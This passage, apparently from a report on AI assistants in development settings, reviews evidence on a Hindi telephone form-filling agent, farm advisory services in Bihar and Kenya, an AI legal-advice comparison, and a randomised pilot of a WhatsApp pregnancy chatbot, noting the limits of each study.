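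A model's errors don't always become errors in the system that uses it. *FormBharo* (2026) describes a telephone agent that fills in enrolment forms for a maternal and child health programme in rural Maharashtra. In tests with scripted Hindi answers, the accuracy of the agent's separate parts didn't predict whether it completed the form. Some errors carried through to the end, others cancelled out, and simple rules corrected many of the model's mistakes. A higher-scoring model might therefore make little difference to the people who call.

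### The help people would otherwise have

An assistant that makes mistakes can still leave people better off if the alternative is worse or doesn't exist. India has fewer than one farm adviser for every 750 farmers, according to figures that Collis and colleagues cite. In a survey of more than 800 users of the services in Bihar and Kenya, respondents were more satisfied than users of earlier digital farm services. But 30% of respondents had a degree or similar qualification, a far higher share than among small farmers generally, and a third of all respondents found the information hard to understand. Half of those who hadn't followed the advice blamed a lack of money or supplies.

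Advice from a person isn't always more accurate either. In Hemrajani's study, evaluators compared emails advising a client about a consumer complaint and scored the human expert's email below those from all the AI models. The study tested one task with one human author, so it doesn't show that models give better legal advice in general.

In the largest live comparison, a pilot, Jha and colleagues randomly assigned about 30,000 WhatsApp users to either the new pregnancy chatbot or an older system that matched questions to prepared answers. Over two weeks, those with the new chatbot sent 57% more substantive messages per person, including more about specific symptoms. They evidently found it more worth talking to, but the pilot didn't measure whether they learned more, sought care sooner or had healthier pregnancies. A separate trial of the chatbot has ethics approval, and some of the groups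 behind the farming services are preparing to measure effects on yields and incomes.
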